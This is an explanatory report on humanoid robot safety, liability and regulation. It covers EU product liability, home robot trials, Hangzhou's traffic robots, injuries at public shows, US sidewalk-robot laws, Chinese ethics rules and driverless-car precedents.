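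The EU's new Machinery Regulation will cover home robots as well as industrial ones. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, sets the rules for who pays if someone gets hurt. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It holds a manufacturer responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from updates or other software the manufacturer controls. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

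### Who pays when the robot drops a pan?

Suppose a European family buys a humanoid in 2027. The owner asks it to carry a pan of hot water from the stove to the sink. It drops the pan, and the water scalds a visiting child. Water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and boiling water does so almost at once. Who may be liable depends on why the pan fell:

| Cause | Who may be liable |
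|---|---|
| A finger motor failed | The robot's manufacturer and the maker of the faulty motor |
| A software update weakened the grip | The manufacturer, even though the robot was sound when sold |
| The AI failed to notice the child | The manufacturer and, if another company supplied the AI, that company too |
| A remote operator made a mistake | Probably the operator's employer, under national negligence law |
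| The owner ignored a warning about hot liquids | The owner, and perhaps the manufacturer if the robot should have refused |
| A hacker used a security flaw | The hacker, and the manufacturer if the flaw made the robot defective |

The family may not know which of these happened. A recording from the robot's camera could be their best evidence, though it also threatens their privacy. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume one if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.

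If the defective robot caused €60,000 in damage and the owner was 25% to blame for letting the child stand beside the stove, the manufacturer would still owe the child the full amount. It could then try to recover €15,000 from the owner under national law. If the water had burned the careless owner instead, the court could reduce the award to €45,000.

In the United States, the result would depend on the state. The child's family could sue the manufacturer for a defective design and the owner for negligence. Many courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as software that stops the robot from carrying hot water near people, would have prevented the injury. The purchase contract might force the owner into private arbitration, but it would usually not bind a visiting child.

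### Should home robots come early or wait?

Older and disabled people could gain the most from early home robots. For someone who cannot reach the floor, a robot that slowly picks up a dropped phone is already useful. Henry Evans, a Californian who lost the use of most of his body after a stroke, has operated a robot called Stretch in his home with small head movements. Teleoperation protects his privacy because he controls the robot himself, so no stranger has to see inside his home.

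Stretch, though, is a wheeled base with a single arm and weighs under 25 kg. Evans's experience supports putting useful robots in homes soon, but it doesn't show that they need to be humanoids. According to Salvador, a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots found benefits for depression and quality of life, and concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered several types of robot, so they cannot show that a humanoid could safely lift or wash someone. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X hopes eventually to help older and disabled people but admits it is still working on these uses.

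The people who need help most are also the least able to deal with a robot's mistakes. A healthy owner can step away from a falling robot or take a pan from its hand, but someone who can't get out of bed can do neither. Robots could reasonably start fetching phones years before they carry soup, and start carrying soup before they help people out of bed.

The commercial argument for putting humanoids in homes early is that they can collect training data there. 1X considers homes the best place to train a general-purpose robot, according to Contrary Research's *1X*. Robots don't encounter unmade beds or drawers full of socks in a factory. If they need that experience to become reliable, a company that waits for perfect reliability before entering homes may never achieve it.

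Companies can get much of the experience that home robots need without selling any robots. The largest gain in Figure's trials came from a dataset of human behaviour. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robot learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone. Physical Intelligence trained its bedroom-tidying model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. For simple chores, a robot may learn much of what it needs from about a hundred varied homes. OpenAI already collects recordings of household chores in its San Francisco laboratory, and could add recordings from homes without first finding customers.

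A company may need many hours of robot use to discover rare accidents. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 hours, it needs about 30,000 hours of use. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day would reach that in a day and a half, but they would also encounter the problem about twice a day in customers' homes.

With 200 robots in employees' homes, the same search would take 75 days, and the problem would probably occur about three times. Employees can receive training and report faults directly, though their families and guests would still need protection. 1X has chosen to place its first robots in employees' homes, and OpenAI has enough employees to do the same before it sells a humanoid.

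## What would have to change before humanoids walk public streets?

A humanoid on a street works among bystanders who have neither trained with it nor agreed to be near it. A family chooses to have a robot in the house, and a factory owner can control who enters the site. Anyone can use a pavement, so a street robot has to cope with toddlers, drunk people, blind people and people who might push it out of curiosity. Several companies' humanoids already appear in public, mostly in China, though OpenAI's does not. In the best-documented cases, they do a few fixed tasks while staff watch them on site or remotely.

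### Why a street is harder than a factory

Robots in a crowd can't keep the distance from people that protects factory workers. DR02, a two-legged robot from the Chinese company DEEP Robotics, is about 1.75 metres tall. If it fell while walking down the middle of a pavement 3 metres wide, it could hit someone at either edge. It could avoid this by stopping whenever a person came within reach, but on a busy pavement it would hardly ever move.

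Even a small chance of falling at each step adds up. A legged robot that walked 5 km a day in 60 cm steps and fell once in a million steps would fall about once every four months. A thousand such robots would fall about eight times a day in total. Traffic makes each fall more dangerous, because a robot that stumbles off a kerb can land in front of a bus. An emergency stop on a pedestrian crossing would leave the robot lying in the road.

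Legs have an advantage over wheels at kerbs, though many kerbs already have ramps that a wheeled robot can use. A typical kerb is about 15 cm high, and DR02 can climb steps of about 25 cm, according to InternetUA, which relays a report by Interesting Engineering. Its casing keeps out dust and strong jets of water, but doesn't help its cameras see through glare or its feet grip wet leaves.

People may also attack the robot. In 2015 vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada. If someone shoved DR02, which weighs 65 kg, it could fall on whoever was standing behind it, whereas a wheeled delivery cart would usually just move.

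### Traffic duty in Hangzhou

The largest public trial with published figures is in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 traffic robots from the local company SUPCON have been working since May 2026. Each is 1.88 m tall, weighs 98 kg and has two arms on a wheeled base. The robots give police hand signals in time with the traffic lights and warn cyclists without helmets, drivers who stop over the line and pedestrians who cross on red. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives their hours as 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., when they move between preset positions without remote control while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

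Human officers still do the enforcement, as Popa (2026) notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. During the evening rush hour at one junction, a police officer directed traffic on one side while a robot worked on the other, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

SUPCON says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut riding without a helmet and crossing the stop line by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and SUPCON gives no comparison with junctions that had no robot. The company also says the robots recognise offences with over 95% accuracy. At a 5% error rate, about 8,500 of the warnings would have been wrong. That rate is tolerable for polite reminders but would be far too high for deciding whether a child is in the robot's way.

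In early October 2026, DEEP Robotics tried DR02 at busy junctions in the same city and in a wetland park. The robot gave similar reminders and helped direct tourists, but could not issue fines. This trial is closer to what Altman was talking about because the robot has legs, but it is still an experiment, and InternetUA does not report how many times the robot fell or people intervened.

### Races, shows and injuries

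Races show how well humanoids can move, but the organisers keep the public away from the robots. The Beijing government (2025) planned for people and robots to run the same course in its April 2026 half-marathon, separated by a barrier or a strip of planting. Some robots would navigate on their own and others would run under remote control.

People can get closer to robots at shows. In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts performance at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The boy had leaned in while the robot was doing a spinning kick. He doubled over in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury, according to Lim (2026) in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*. Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance at a festival, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and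 hit a spectator.

Accounts differ on who controlled the robot in Xinjiang. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines, but RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the boy's parents said staff were operating it. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, it had no technical fault, and the boy was kicked because nobody had kept the audience out of range.

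Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons. The factory limit for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen is 220 newtons, so if Lim's figure is right, the kick that badly hurt this child was within that limit. Any force limit for public places will have to be based on what a child's body can safely withstand.

People can also misuse a robot deliberately. In October 2026, police in Cologne, Germany, seized a humanoid that had allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl indecently. They were investigating whether two young people had deliberately controlled it, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*. Police need to be able to find out who was controlling a robot, because better balance or a better AI model would not prevent this kind of misuse.

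More powerful machines are on the way. Unitree designed its H2-X for security and rescue work and says it can kick in a car door. The day after the company unveiled it in October, the robot failed a side flip at an event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A failed stunt is weak evidence of how often the robot would fall while walking, but it is a good reason to keep spectators well back.

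### Is "several more years" realistic?

Altman did not expect humanoids to be common on streets for several more years, but a few streets already have supervised ones. SUPCON has nearly 50 in about eight Chinese cities and expects almost 200 by the end of 2026. Hangzhou has only 15 robots for more than 12 million people. Humanoids are still a novelty elsewhere, and one that walked through Manhattan in October made pedestrians stop, according to CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets*.

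A shortage of robots is unlikely to keep humanoids off public streets. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make more than 100,000 over the full year, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026).

Evidence of safety will take longer. If all 15 Hangzhou robots worked every day from the start of May to 20 August, they ran for about 18,000 hours. Even if they hurt nobody in that time, that would only give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one injury every 6,000 hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one serious injury per million hours, a city would need three million hours without one. Two hundred robots working 11 hours a day would take about 3.7 years to run that long, and those hours would provide little evidence about robots with legs.

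Altman's estimate is therefore reasonable for supervised humanoids in selected districts, and possibly too cautious for China. The end of the decade seems early for unsupervised humanoids that routinely walk among crowds.

### Do sidewalk-robot laws cover humanoids?

Many US states already allow delivery robots on sidewalks, but their laws describe small robots on wheels. The table compares the limits in three of these laws, as first passed, with the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey and with 1X's much lighter NEO.

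| State law | Weight limit without cargo | Speed limit on sidewalks | Average humanoid (66 kg) | NEO (30 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph | Too heavy | Too heavy |
| Washington, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph | Too heavy | Light enough |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph | Light enough | Light enough |

A robot's purpose matters as well as its weight. Washington's law covers devices intended primarily to transport property, so a humanoid that delivered groceries might qualify, but one that walked to a building site or directed traffic would not.

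The speed limits also don't address the main danger, which is that the robot falls on someone. DR02 has a top speed of 1.5 metres a second, or 3.4 mph, well below all three limits. At that speed its kinetic energy is about 73 joules. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m high, a fall would release about 570 joules, nearly eight times as much, even from a standstill. A law written for humanoids would need to limit how often they fall and how hard they land.

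San Francisco took a stricter approach in 2017 with a permit scheme for testing delivery robots. It allowed three robots per company and nine across the city, limited them to 3 mph and required a human operator within 30 feet. The robots could use only certain streets with wide enough sidewalks. These rules would suit early tests of humanoids better than the state laws would, because a person close by can keep children back. But they would leave companies no commercial reason to use robots for deliveries, since the operator could carry the parcel.

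Some residents object even to delivery robots that have no legs. The Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026) reports on a Philadelphia professor's protest against them. Pedestrians share the pavement with these robots even if they never order anything.

### China's new rules

China's first city law specifically for robots with AI and a physical body took effect in Hangzhou on 1 May 2026, the month SUPCON's robots started work. The law provides for codes that make each robot traceable and for "sandbox" supervision, which lets companies test new technology under looser rules, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026).

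The city's draft of the law, published in August 2025, encouraged police to use robots for patrols and security checks. It also proposed an "observation period" in which officials would prefer reminders and warnings to penalties, as long as public safety, data and consumers' rights were protected. The draft had no article on when or where a robot may walk in a street. Leniency helps companies learn quickly, but it exposes bystanders to some of the risk without their consent.

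The national government is also adding rules. CGTN (2026) reports that each humanoid will get a 29-digit identity code. The code would help police in a case like Cologne's only if officials could link it to whoever was operating the robot. Passers-by could report the code only if the robot displayed it like a car's number plate.

On 30 November, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines call for prominent markers identifying the machines as robots and require that people be able to suspend or take over their operation. The industry ministry has since proposed an ethics standard for humanoids that work closely with people, including in public services. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports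 that the standard would require tamper-proof IDs, and AiSeek reports that it would require consent before intimate contact. The proposal is open for public comment until 9 December.

These proposals cover identity, deception and emotional attachment more fully than the risk of a 65 kg machine falling over in a crowd. Standards for that risk may follow, since China wants at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, some of them on safety, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (People's Daily, 2026).

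### Driverless cars as a precedent

Governments have let driverless cars onto public roads in stages. California has separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. In China, a January 2026 draft from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, would have companies on designated roads first test their cars, then carry people or goods on a trial basis, and then run a trial commercial service.

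Hangzhou has more detailed rules for driverless vehicles than its draft law had for humanoids. A city regulation in force since May 2024 covers cars and "functional unmanned vehicles", such as delivery carts. Under draft measures to implement it, operators would need a remote monitoring centre with live video and stored driving data, and the city would publish the areas where the vehicles may go. A wheeled traffic robot could fit this scheme with few changes, but a two-legged one is hard to classify as a vehicle.

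Staged release can work. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars covered 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But Google started the project in 2009 and didn't open fully driverless rides to the public until 2020.

If companies need a permit to operate, regulators can also stop them by suspending it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, which is normally safe, and dragged her about 6 metres because its software had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety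 information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

A humanoid could make the same kind of mistake. Kneeling before a shutdown is normally safer than collapsing, but not if a child is crouching beside the robot. Regulators would need the robot's recordings to find out what happened, so a humanoid permit should require companies to hand them over, along with a count of all falls, collisions and interventions.

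Humanoids could go through similar stages. Hangzhou has a 4,600-square-metre outdoor ground for testing robots in rain, in heat and on stairs. The next stage could be a few marked streets with an attendant beside each robot, followed by remote supervision if the robots rarely fell. Shenzhen plans a "robot-friendly" district, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Shenzhen to open China's first 'robot-friendly' demonstration zone* (2025). Changing the streets may be easier than building a robot that can handle every street, much as SoftBank found it easier to change the server rack.

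The comparison with self-driving cars fails in several ways. A car has one job, and regulators can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A humanoid may have hundreds of jobs, and nobody has a comparable injury rate for people who carry parcels down a street. Unlike a car, a humanoid also has to keep its balance after it stops. But at walking pace it is much less likely than a car to kill someone, so a city could reasonably accept less evidence before allowing a small trial.

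A city that admits driverless cars safer than human drivers can expect to save lives, because crashes involving human drivers kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. Humanoids offer no similar benefit, because people on foot rarely kill anyone. They would almost certainly add to the danger on the pavement, however well they walked, so a city would have to decide whether their work there was worth the risk.
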